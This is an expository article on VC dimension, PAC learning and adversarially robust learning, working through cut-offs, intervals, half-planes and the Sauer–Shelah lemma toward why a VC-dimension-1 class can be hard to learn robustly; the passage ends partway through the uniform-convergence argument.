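# VC dimension, and why a class of VC dimension 1 can still be hard to learn robustly

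## Learning from examples, and being tested on perturbed ones

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of a collection of yes/no classifiers is the largest number of points on which the collection can produce every pattern of labels. It measures how rich the collection is. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learning method needs, uses it to determine which collections a computer can learn from examples and roughly how many examples that takes. The theory assumes that test points come from the same source as training points and arrive unaltered. Robust learning instead requires a classifier to be accurate even when an adversary may shift each test point slightly before it is labeled. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) described a collection of VC dimension 1, about as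 simple as collections get, that no learner can learn robustly if it must choose a classifier from the collection.

### Learning without an adversary

A learning problem starts with a set of points $\mathcal{X}$, such as medical images or instrument readings on a scale from 0 to 10. Every point comes with a label, +1 or −1 (ill or healthy, say). The pairs $(x, y)$ of points and labels follow an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The learner receives a training sample $S$ of $m$ pairs drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier, a rule that labels every point in $\mathcal{X}$, including those not in the sample.

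With no restriction on the rules, a learner could memorise: repeat the label of each training point and answer −1 everywhere else. So the theory fixes a set of classifiers in advance, the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, and compares the learner with the best member of that set. For the instrument readings a natural class is the set of all cut-offs,

$$h_a(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x \ge a \\ -1 & \text{if } x < a, \end{cases}$$

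with one classifier for each number $a$.

Two quantities describe how good a classifier is. Its risk is the probability of a wrong label on a fresh example, and its empirical risk is the share of wrong labels on the training sample:

$$R(h;\mathcal{D}) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)\neq y], \qquad \hat{R}(h;S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The goal is low risk, but the learner can compute only the empirical risk because it does not know $\mathcal{D}$. The obvious approach is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns a member of $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest empirical risk.

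Suppose the sample has six readings, with label −1 at 1, 2.5 and 4, and label +1 at 6, 7.5 and 9. Every cut-off above 4 and up to 6 fits all six, and ERM may return any of them. If readings are spread evenly over the scale and the right cut-off is 5, a learner that returns 4.4 mislabels those between 4.4 and 5, which are 6% of all readings. Its risk is therefore 0.06, although its empirical risk is 0.

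No learner can promise a risk of exactly zero from a finite sample, and after a freak sample (six readings that all happen to lie below 2) it can promise very little. The standard guarantee has a tolerance for each of these troubles. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and it goes by the name of probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. A learner $A$ has the guarantee for $\mathcal{H}$ if for every accuracy $\varepsilon$ and every failure probability $\delta$, both between 0 and 1, there is a sample size $m$ such that

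$$\Pr_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^m}\big[\,R(A(S);\mathcal{D}) \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ under which some member of $\mathcal{H}$ has zero risk. The order of the quantifiers is important. The number $m$ may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but not on $\mathcal{D}$, so an opponent could look at $m$ first and then choose the nastiest distribution available. The smallest $m$ for which some learner succeeds is the sample complexity of the class.

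For cut-offs a short argument bounds it. Let $a^*$ be the right cut-off. Mark the stretch just below $a^*$ that holds a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability, and another such stretch just above. If at least one training reading falls into each, then every cut-off that fits the sample lies inside one of the two stretches. Such a cut-off errs only between itself and $a^*$, so its risk is at most $\varepsilon$. All $m$ readings miss a given stretch with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so the chance of missing at least one of the two is at most $2e^{-\varepsilon m}$, and this drops to $\delta$ once

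$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a risk of at most 5% with 99% confidence, 106 readings are enough, however the readings are distributed. (Distributions that put a lump of probability on a single reading need a little more care, but the number is the same.)

The argument leaned on the existence of a cut-off with zero risk. Learning theorists call this the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting there is no such assumption, and the learner has to come close to the best member of the class, whatever that member's risk may be:

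$$R(A(S);\mathcal{D}) \le \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R(h;\mathcal{D}) + \varepsilon, \quad \text{again with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

If random errors flip one label in ten, the best cut-off has risk 0.10, and an agnostic learner must achieve risk at most $0.10 + \varepsilon$.

ERM is a proper learner, meaning that it always returns a member of $\mathcal{H}$. An improper learner may return any classifier, such as a majority vote of several members, but it is still compared with the best single member of $\mathcal{H}$. Voting does not help with cut-offs. For example, a vote among cut-offs at 4.4, 5.1 and 5.8 gives +1 exactly from 5.1 upwards, which is the same as the middle cut-off. In other classes, a vote can be a function outside $\mathcal{H}$.

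### An adversary at test time

The robust version of the problem grew out of image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for tiny pixel changes that would make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. They found a barely visible change that worked for every network and image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and many of these also fooled other networks, including networks trained on separate data.

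To make a learning problem out of this, Montasser and colleagues describe the adversary by a perturbation map $\mathcal{U}$, which assigns to each point $x$ a set $\mathcal{U}(x)$ of points that the adversary may put in its place. The usual choice is a ball of fixed radius $\gamma$,

$$\mathcal{U}(x) = \{z\in\mathcal{X} : \rho(x,z)\le\gamma\},$$

where $\rho$ is some measure of distance. For images, $\rho$ is often the largest change to any single pixel, so that a small ball contains only pictures that look alike. On the instrument's scale the ball is the interval from $x-\gamma$ to $x+\gamma$. The general definition allows sets of any shape, as long as none is empty, and this generality has practical uses: Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars, an attack that a ball of tiny pixel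 changes would not cover. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, spell out a further assumption, that the learner knows the map.

A classifier now has to be right on the whole of $\mathcal{U}(x)$. Its robust loss on an example is

$$\ell_{\mathcal{U}}(h;(x,y)) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(z)\neq y \text{ for at least one } z\in\mathcal{U}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

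This is the largest value, or supremum (sup), that $\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y]$ takes as $z$ ranges over $\mathcal{U}(x)$. The supremum gives the adversary the last move: it knows the classifier and the correct label, and one bad point in the set is all it needs.

With a cut-off at 5 and a radius of $\gamma = 0.5$, a reading of 5.3 with label +1 has ordinary loss 0, because 5.3 lies above the cut-off. But the adversary can replace 5.3 with anything from 4.8 to 5.8, and the classifier outputs −1 at 4.9, so the robust loss is 1. For a reading of 5.6 with label +1, the adversary can go no lower than 5.1, so both losses are 0. More generally, the classifier $h_a$ has robust loss 1 at every reading from $a-\gamma$ up to (but not including) $a+\gamma$, whatever its label, because the interval around the reading contains both points that $h_a$ labels +1 and points that it labels −1.

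The formula uses the label of the original point, which the perturbation does not change. This makes sense for an invisible change to a photograph. For the instrument, it means the perturbation is a measurement error, so a patient whose reading should have been 5.3 is still ill when the display shows 4.9.

The average of the robust loss over fresh examples is the robust risk,

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y]\Big].$$

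The PAC guarantee and the realizable and agnostic settings carry over with robust risk in place of risk. "Realizable" now means that some member of $\mathcal{H}$ has zero *robust* risk, which is a stronger assumption. Suppose readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the right cut-off is 5. The classifier $h_5$ has risk 0 but robust risk 0.1, because a tenth of all readings lie within 0.5 of the cut-off, and no other cut-off does better. The problem is therefore realizable in the ordinary sense but agnostic in the robust sense. It becomes robustly realizable if no readings occur between 4.5 and 5.5. If the adversary cannot change $x$ at all, then $\mathcal{U}(x)=\{x\}$ and every definition reduces to its ordinary form.

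The learner trains on unaltered examples from $\mathcal{D}$ with their correct labels (or, in the agnostic setting, with whatever labels $\mathcal{D}$ supplies), and the adversary acts only at test time. Montasser and colleagues distinguish this from learning from a sample that someone has tampered with, which has its own literature. The learner has to infer, from a finite number of clean examples, a classifier that is correct throughout a neighbourhood of nearly every point it has not seen.

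### Minimizing robust errors on the sample

ERM has a natural counterpart. Robust empirical risk minimization, or RERM, returns a member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training sample:

$$\hat{h} \in \arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \ell_{\mathcal{U}}(h;(x,y)).$$

The learner can work this out because it knows $\mathcal{U}$, so it can consider every perturbation the adversary could make to each training point. In the six readings above, with $\gamma=0.5$, the adversary can move the negative reading at 4 up to 4.5 and the positive reading at 6 down to 5.5. The range of acceptable cut-offs therefore shrinks from "above 4 and up to 6" to "above 4.5 and up to 5.5".

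RERM works well for cut-offs. Suppose $a^*$ has zero robust risk and RERM returns some larger $a$. The new cut-off makes no robust errors on negative readings, and it errs robustly only on positive readings below $a+\gamma$. It made no robust error on the sample, so every positive training reading is at least $a+\gamma$, and all its errors fall among positive readings lower than any in the sample. Similarly, if RERM returns a smaller $a$, all its errors fall among negative readings higher than any in the sample. The two-stretches argument then applies as before, with one stretch at the bottom of the positive readings and one at the top of the negative ones, and it gives the same $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$. The 106 readings therefore suffice again, whatever the radius.

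With neural networks nobody can carry out RERM exactly, and the practical substitute is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimization wrapped around a maximization,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations (and not the sample), and $\delta$ for one such perturbation rather than a failure probability. The function $L$ is a smooth stand-in for the 0/1 loss, such as the cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Training replaces the expectation by examples from the sample. For each one, the procedure starts somewhere in the ball around $x$ and takes repeated small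 steps in a direction that raises the loss, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss at the perturbed point it has reached, and goes on to the next examples.

Adversarial training differs from RERM in three ways. Its loss is a surrogate, its inner search may stop at a perturbation that is bad but not the worst, and its outer search over $\theta$ is not guaranteed to find the best network. Mądry and colleagues tested the inner search from 100,000 random starts around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that the search does about as well as gradient methods can, but, as they acknowledged, it doesn't rule out an isolated, much worse perturbation that such methods miss. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, accordingly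 treats adversarial training methods as heuristics for implementing RERM, and studies what a learner could do with exact RERM.

Adversarial training is a heuristic, and the robustness it achieves on the training sample does not carry over well to new data. Montasser cites experiments that Schmidt and colleagues published in 2018, in which adversarially trained networks had low robust error on the training set but high robust error on fresh examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri point to a related effect, robust overfitting, in which further training keeps lowering the robust loss on the sample while robustness on new examples gets worse. The experiments alone do not show the cause, which might be the approximations, the size of the networks, or the principle of minimizing robust errors on a sample.

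A theoretical analysis can separate these possibilities. We can assume the learner has an exact RERM, so that approximation plays no role, and replace the large network with a class as simple as the cut-offs. Cut-offs were easy to learn robustly, but the argument relied on their orderly geometry at every step, so it may not apply to other classes. The general question is whether a class that is simple enough to learn from few examples is also simple enough to learn robustly.

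## VC dimension and how shattering is checked point by point

To answer that question, we first need an exact meaning for "simple". One measure, from *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971), is the number of different label patterns that a class produces on a finite list of points. On the six readings of the earlier example, all the cut-offs together produce only seven patterns, because the labels depend only on which of the seven gaps the cut-off falls into. The number of classifiers in the class is a poor measure, since there are infinitely many cut-offs and 106 readings were still enough to learn them.

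### Shattering and the order of the quantifiers

Take $k$ distinct points $x_1,\dots,x_k$. Every classifier $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ turns them into a pattern of $k$ labels, $(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_k))$. There are $2^k$ conceivable patterns, and the class shatters the set $\{x_1,\dots,x_k\}$ if its members produce all of them:

$$\forall\, y_1,\dots,y_k\in\{+1,-1\}\;\; \exists\, h\in\mathcal{H}\;\; \forall i:\; h(x_i)=y_i.$$

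The VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, written $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})$ or $d$, is the size of the largest set that $\mathcal{H}$ shatters. If $\mathcal{H}$ shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, split the calculation of a VC dimension into two parts, and the two parts are not symmetric. For the lower bound $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})\ge d$, one well-chosen set is enough:

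$$\exists\, x_1,\dots,x_d\;\; \forall\, y_1,\dots,y_d\;\; \exists\, h\in\mathcal{H}\;\; \forall i:\; h(x_i)=y_i.$$

For the upper bound $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})\le d$, every set of $d+1$ distinct points has to fail, though each may fail on a different pattern:

$$\forall\, x_1,\dots,x_{d+1}\;\; \exists\, y_1,\dots,y_{d+1}\;\; \forall\, h\in\mathcal{H}\;\; \exists i:\; h(x_i)\ne y_i.$$

A class that produces all patterns on a set also produces all patterns on every subset. So if it shatters no set of $d+1$ points, it shatters no larger set either, and larger sets don't need to be checked.

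For the lower bound, we first fix $k$ points and then check that the class can produce all $2^k$ patterns of labels on them. If we could place the points after seeing the labels, cut-offs would pass this test for any number of points, because we could put the points with label −1 on the left, those with label +1 on the right, and the cut-off in between.

### Four classes worked through

**Cut-offs on a line.** The classifier $h_a$ gives +1 from $a$ upwards. A single point, say 3, gets −1 from $h_8$ and +1 from $h_2$, so the class shatters it and the VC dimension is at least 1. For two points, say 3 and 7, the check looks like this:

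| Label at 3 | Label at 7 | Cut-off that produces the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | $a=8$ |
| −1 | +1 | $a=5$ |
| +1 | +1 | $a=2$ |
| +1 | −1 | none |

A cut-off that gives +1 at 3 must also give +1 at every point to the right of 3. The same is true at any other point, so no cut-off can label two points +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the VC dimension is exactly 1.

**Intervals.** Now let each classifier give +1 on one interval $[a,b]$ and −1 outside it. Two points pose no difficulty, since an interval can cover both of them, either one alone, or neither. On three points the class produces seven of the eight patterns:

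| Label at 2 | Label at 5 | Label at 8 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | $[9,10]$ |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | $[1,3]$ |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | $[4,6]$ |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | $[7,9]$ |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | $[1,6]$ |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | $[4,9]$ |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | $[1,9]$ |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | none |

Any interval that contains the two outer points of a set of three also contains the middle one. Intervals can therefore produce only seven of the eight patterns on any three points. Shattering requires all eight, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

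**Half-planes.** The points are now pairs $(u,v)$, and each classifier gives +1 on a straight line and on one side of it, and −1 on the other side. Take the three points $A=(0,0)$, $B=(4,0)$ and $C=(0,4)$.

| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Where the classifier gives +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | $u\ge -1$ |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | $u\ge 5$ |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | $u+v\le 2$ |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | $u+v\ge 2$ |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | $u\ge 2$ |
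| +1 | −1 | +1 | $u\le 2$ |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | $v\ge 2$ |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | $v\le 2$ |

So the VC dimension is at least 3. Three points on a line cannot be shattered, because a half-plane that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, but the lower bound requires only one set of three points that can be shattered.

The upper bound requires an argument that covers every arrangement of four points. The argument uses the fact that a half-plane containing two points also contains the segment between them. There are two cases.

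- One of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. (Arrangements with three or four points in a line belong here, with a flattened triangle.) Give the three corners +1 and the remaining point −1. A half-plane that contains the corners contains the whole triangle, so no classifier in the class produces this pattern.
- The four points are the corners of a four-sided figure without dents. Give one pair of opposite corners +1 and the other pair −1. The two diagonals cross, and the crossing point would have to lie on the +1 side, as part of the first diagonal, and on the −1 side, as part of the second.

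Half-planes therefore cannot shatter any set of four points, and their VC dimension is 3. On the corners of a square, they still produce 14 of the 16 patterns, missing only the two in which opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

**Classifiers that mark exactly one point.** For each point $z$ of some set $\mathcal{X}$, let $h_z$ give −1 at $z$ and +1 everywhere else. $\mathcal{X}$ could be a line, a plane or a list of names, provided it has at least two points. The class shatters any single point $u$: $h_u$ gives it −1 and any other member gives it +1. For two points $u$ and $v$:

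| Label at $u$ | Label at $v$ | Marked point |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | $u$ |
| +1 | −1 | $v$ |
| +1 | +1 | any third point |
| −1 | −1 | none |

This class also has VC dimension 1, although it looks nothing like the cut-offs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set a more general version as an exercise, in which each classifier marks exactly $k$ points of a finite set $\mathcal{X}$. For the class to shatter $m$ points, some classifier must mark all of them, which requires $m\le k$. Another must mark none of them, so its $k$ marks must fit among the other $|\mathcal{X}|-m$ points, which requires $m\le|\mathcal{X}|-k$. When both conditions hold, the class can also produce every other pattern on the $m$ points, so its VC dimension is the smaller of $k$ and $|\mathcal{X}|-k$.

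### Counting parameters, and counting classifiers

In the examples so far, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters needed to specify a classifier, though this does not hold for every class. A cut-off takes one number and an interval takes two. A rectangle in the plane with sides parallel to the axes takes four, and the class of these rectangles has VC dimension 4. They shatter four points arranged as a diamond, but they cannot shatter any five points. To see this, pick a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point from the five, and label those +1 and the rest −1. Any rectangle that contains the chosen points also contains the rest, so no rectangle produces this labelling.

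A sine wave breaks the pattern. Let $f_\omega$ give +1 where $\sin(\omega x)>0$ and −1 elsewhere, with a single free parameter $\omega$. Fix the points 2, 4 and 8. Eight values of $\omega$ then produce all eight patterns:

| $\omega$ | Label at 2 | Label at 4 | Label at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi/16$ | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| $3\pi/16$ | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| $5\pi/16$ | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| $7\pi/16$ | +1 | −1 | −1 |
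| $9\pi/16$ | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| $11\pi/16$ | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| $13\pi/16$ | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| $15\pi/16$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The table follows a rule that works for any number of points, and the textbook gives the idea as a hint. Fix the points $2,4,8,\dots,2^d$. For a wanted pattern $y_1,\dots,y_d$, write down a number between 0 and 1 in binary,

$$b = 0.b_1b_2\dots b_d1, \qquad b_i = 0 \text{ if } y_i=+1, \quad b_i=1 \text{ if } y_i=-1,$$

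and set $\omega=\pi b$. At the point $2^i$ the classifier looks at the sign of $\sin(\pi\, 2^i b)$. Multiplying $b$ by $2^i$ moves the binary point $i$ places to the right, which leaves a whole number whose last digit is $b_i$, plus a fraction. The extra 1 at the end of $b$ keeps the fraction from being zero. The sine of $\pi$ times such a number is positive when the whole part is even and negative when it is odd, so the sign is + exactly when $b_i=0$. The class therefore shatters $d$ points for every $d$, and its VC dimension is infinite.

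The sine class does not shatter every set. On the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, the pattern (+1, +1, −1, +1) is impossible. The first two labels force $\omega$ to lie between 0 and $\pi/2$ (up to full turns), the third then forces it to be at least $\pi/3$, and in that range $\sin(4\omega)$ is negative. An infinite VC dimension only requires one shattered set of each size. The "sine slalom" picture in mlweb.loria.fr's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* is a little misleading because it places the points after the labels are chosen, which shows a much weaker property, as the cut-offs showed. The class does have infinite VC dimension, but proving it requires points chosen before the labels, such as the powers of 2.

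The trick stores the whole pattern in the digits of $\omega$, so it needs unlimited precision. On a computer that keeps $\omega$ in 32 bits there are at most $2^{32}$ sine classifiers, and this caps the VC dimension at 32. The general rule for a finite class is

$$\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}) \le \log_2|\mathcal{H}|.$$

Shattering $d$ points takes $2^d$ different patterns, and each classifier produces only one pattern on a given set, so $|\mathcal{H}|$ must be at least $2^d$. A class of 1,000 classifiers therefore has VC dimension at most 9. The bound is exact for the class of all 1,024 possible ways to label ten points, which has VC dimension 10. It can also be very loose for other classes. For a million cut-offs placed at the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, the bound is 19, but the VC dimension is 1.

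### VC dimension 1 as a test on pairs

For $d=1$ the upper bound becomes a statement about two points at a time. A class has VC dimension at most 1 if and only if, for every pair of distinct points, at least one of the four patterns

$$(+1,+1),\quad (+1,-1),\quad (-1,+1),\quad (-1,-1)$$

is missing. If the class also has at least two different members, its VC dimension is exactly 1, because two different classifiers disagree at some point and the class shatters that point.

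With cut-offs, the missing pattern is always (+1, −1) from left to right, but in general different pairs can miss different patterns. For the instrument readings from 0 to 10 and $k=0,1,\dots,9$, let the $k$-th classifier give −1 to readings from $k$ up to (but not including) $k+1$ and +1 to all others. Two readings in the same interval, such as 3.2 and 3.7, always get the same label, so both mixed patterns are missing. Two readings in different intervals, such as 3.2 and 5.1, can get either mixed pattern, but no classifier gives −1 to both. A reading of exactly 10 gets +1 from every classifier, so any pair that includes it lacks two patterns. These three cases cover all pairs, so no pair is shattered, and the class has VC dimension 1.

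The argument never used the fact that the marked sets are intervals. The sets on which the classifiers give −1 may be scattered over the whole domain and contain any number of points. As long as no two classifiers mark a common point, every pair of points falls into one of the three cases:

| The two points | Patterns that can occur | Patterns missing for certain |
|---|---|---|
| at least one lies in no marked set | that point always gets +1 | both patterns with −1 there |
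| both lie in the same marked set | (−1, −1) and (+1, +1) | both mixed patterns |
| they lie in two different marked sets | the mixed patterns, perhaps (+1, +1) | (−1, −1) |

Montasser and colleagues use these cases to show that a class they build for the robust problem has VC dimension at most 1.

Adding a single classifier to an infinite class can raise its VC dimension. For example, a classifier that gives +1 between 3 and 4 and −1 everywhere else produces the pattern (+1, −1) at the readings 3.5 and 7. The cut-offs lacked that pattern, so adding this classifier to them makes all four patterns occur and raises the VC dimension to 2. It rises no further because the cut-offs produce only four patterns on three points, and one extra classifier brings the total to at most five of the eight required.

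### How fast the number of patterns grows

The VC dimension records only the last size at which the count of patterns can reach $2^n$. The growth function records the count at every size:

$$\tau_{\mathcal{H}}(n) = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; \big|\{(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_n)) : h\in\mathcal{H}\}\big|.$$

Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined the growth function in terms of probability. They used a collection of events instead of a class of classifiers, and counted the different subsamples that the events pick out of a sample instead of counting patterns. For rays on a line, which correspond to our cut-offs, they found that the growth function on $n$ points is $n+1$. For intervals it is $\tfrac{n(n+1)}{2}+1$, because the points labeled +1 must be consecutive if there are any. The open subsets of a segment pick out every subset of any finite sample, so their growth function is $2^n$.

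At $n=d+1$ the count falls below $2^n$, but perhaps only by one pattern, as it did for the intervals. It is not obvious that so small a loss should have much effect on larger sets. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that the effect is enormous. If $\mathcal{H}$ has VC dimension $d$, then for every $n$

$$\tau_{\mathcal{H}}(n) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i},$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ of $n$ points. For $n>d+1$ the sum is at most $(en/d)^d$, a polynomial in $n$. For $d=1$ it is $1+n$. A class of VC dimension 1 therefore produces at most 11 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns on ten points.

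| $n$ | All patterns, $2^n$ | At most, if $d=1$ | At most, if $d=2$ | At most, if $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 211 | 1,351 |
| 100 | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ | 101 | 5,051 | 166,751 |

The growth function of a class either equals $2^n$ for every $n$ or is bounded by a polynomial from some point on. It can't grow at an intermediate rate such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$.

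Cut-offs meet the bound exactly. So do the classifiers that mark one point of an infinite set, which produce $n+1$ patterns on $n$ points because the mark falls on one of them or on none. Intervals also meet the bound, with $d=2$. Half-planes fall short of it, since for $d=3$ and four points the bound is $1+4+6+4=15$ and half-planes produce 14 patterns.

The textbook proof uses a slightly stronger statement that is easier to prove than the lemma. On any finite set $C$, the number of patterns is at most the number of subsets of $C$ that the class shatters, counting the empty set. The lemma follows because a class of VC dimension $d$ can only shatter subsets with $d$ points or fewer, and the sum above counts all subsets of those sizes.

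The stronger statement follows by induction on the size of $C$. If $C$ has one point, the class produces either one pattern and shatters only the empty set, or two patterns and shatters the point as well. For a larger set, we remove one point $c$ and look at the patterns on the remaining points.

1. Let $Y_0$ be the set of all patterns that occur on the remaining points, and $Y_1$ the set of those that occur with both labels at $c$. A pattern in $Y_1$ comes from two patterns on the full set and every other pattern in $Y_0$ from one, so the full set has $|Y_0|+|Y_1|$ patterns.
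2. By the induction hypothesis, $|Y_0|$ is at most the number of shattered subsets that do not contain $c$.
3. Treat $Y_1$ as a class in its own right on the remaining points. By the induction hypothesis, $|Y_1|$ is at most the number of subsets $B$ that $Y_1$ shatters. Every pattern in $Y_1$ is available with either label at $c$, so for each such $B$ the original class shatters $B$ together with $c$. Hence $|Y_1|$ is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain $c$.
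4. No subset falls under both counts, so the two bounds add up to the statement.

As a check, cut-offs on three points give four patterns, (−,−,−), (−,−,+), (−,+,+) and (+,+,+). Removing the leftmost point leaves three patterns, (−,−), (−,+) and (+,+). Only (+,+) occurred with both labels on the leftmost point, so the original count is $3+1=4$. There are also four shattered subsets, the empty set and the three single points.

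Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced a version of the lemma in 1968, in a three-page paper that had no room for the proof. Bottou (2013) recounts in *In hindsight* that the paper did not yet spell out the dimension now named after them. They published a proof in 1971, using an induction that splits the patterns in much the same way. Their bound was weaker because the sum ran to $d+1$ instead of $d$. For $d=1$ and ten points, it gives "fewer than 56", while the sharp bound gives 11. Norbert Sauer proved the sharp version in a 1972 paper whose only stated motivation was a question from Paul Erdős. Bottou reports in the web note *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* that Sauer told him he had found the proof within a few weeks of a visit by Erdős to Calgary.

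Shelah (1972), in *A Combinatorial Problem*, reached the result through mathematical logic, while solving problems of Erdős and Makkai and applying the solutions to model theory. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit both Shelah and Micha Perles, and repeat a story that Perles forgot his proof and proved the result again when asked about it years later. Bollobás and Radcliffe (1995), in *Defect Sauer results*, treat the proofs by Sauer, by Shelah, and by Vapnik and Chervonenkis as independent. Bottou is less sure, and thinks Erdős's question probably began with the 1968 announcement.

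### What "pointwise" means

The shattering check is pointwise, meaning that it uses only the labels at the listed points, as every calculation above did. The formula for shattering contains only the values $h(x_1),\dots,h(x_k)$, so two classifiers that agree at those $k$ points count as one pattern, however much they differ at points very close by.

The definition of VC dimension does not use distance. Suppose we shuffle the readings on the scale one-to-one and carry each classifier's labels along with the points. Each pair of points still lacks the labeling pattern it lacked before, so the shuffled cut-offs still have VC dimension 1. But a shuffled cut-off may switch between +1 and −1 many times within any stretch, however short. The argument that made cut-offs easy to learn robustly used the order of the readings, which the shuffle destroys.

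When the test point is unaltered, the labels $h$ gives to the neighbours of $x$ don't matter, because the ordinary loss at $x$ depends only on $h(x)$. If the correct labels of $n$ points are fixed and a class of VC dimension 1 produces at most $n+1$ label patterns on them, then it also produces at most $n+1$ patterns of right and wrong answers. This correspondence makes the VC dimension useful in ordinary learning, where a finite value guarantees that a class is learnable.

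The robust loss depends on $h(z)$ for every $z$ in the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}(x)$. Suppose each classifier marks one point of the scale with −1 and labels every other point +1, the radius is 0.5, and a reading of 5 has correct label +1. The classifiers that mark 5.2 and 9 give the same labels on any list of points that contains neither 5.2 nor 9, so a shattering check on that list counts them as one pattern. At the reading of 5, however, the first has robust loss 1, because the adversary can move 5 to 5.2, and the second has robust loss 0. Classifiers with the same label pattern can therefore have different patterns of robust loss, so the bound of $n+1$ on the number of label patterns on $n$ points does not limit the number of robust loss patterns.

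## What a finite VC dimension guarantees in ordinary learning

For a class of yes/no classifiers and the ordinary 0/1 loss, the following four statements are equivalent.

1. The VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ is finite.
2. $\mathcal{H}$ has the uniform convergence property: on a large enough sample, empirical risk is close to risk for all members of $\mathcal{H}$ at once.
3. ERM learns $\mathcal{H}$, even in the agnostic setting.
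4. Some learner, proper or improper, learns $\mathcal{H}$.

This is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) traces to the 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The theorem needs a technical condition, which the usual classes meet, to ensure that the probabilities in the proof exist. One consequence is that if any learner, proper or improper, can learn a class, then ERM can learn it too, though an improper learner may need fewer examples.

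### Close for every member at once

Uniform convergence means that for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a sample size from which on

$$\Pr_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^m}\Big[\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big|R(h;\mathcal{D})-\hat{R}(h;S)\big|\le\varepsilon\,\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$. For one classifier, chosen before anyone looks at the sample, this is easy. Its errors on the examples are like tosses of a biased coin, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ by $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.05$ that is about 1.3%.

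But ERM chooses its classifier after looking at the sample, and it favours members of the class that happen to do well there. Suppose the readings are spread evenly over the scale and all have label +1, and the class consists of all classifiers that give +1 at finitely many points and −1 elsewhere. Each member has risk 1, and its empirical risk is almost surely 1 as well, because the sample almost surely misses the points where it gives +1. But for every sample, some member gives +1 exactly at the sampled readings and has empirical risk 0. The largest gap between risk and empirical risk in the class is therefore 1, however many examples the learner has.

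When uniform convergence does hold, ERM works for a simple reason. Let $\hat{h}$ be the classifier that ERM returns and $h^*$ the best member of the class, and suppose that every gap is at most $\varepsilon/2$. Then

$$R(\hat{h}) \le \hat{R}(\hat{h})+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le \hat{R}(h^*)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le R(h^*)+\varepsilon.$$

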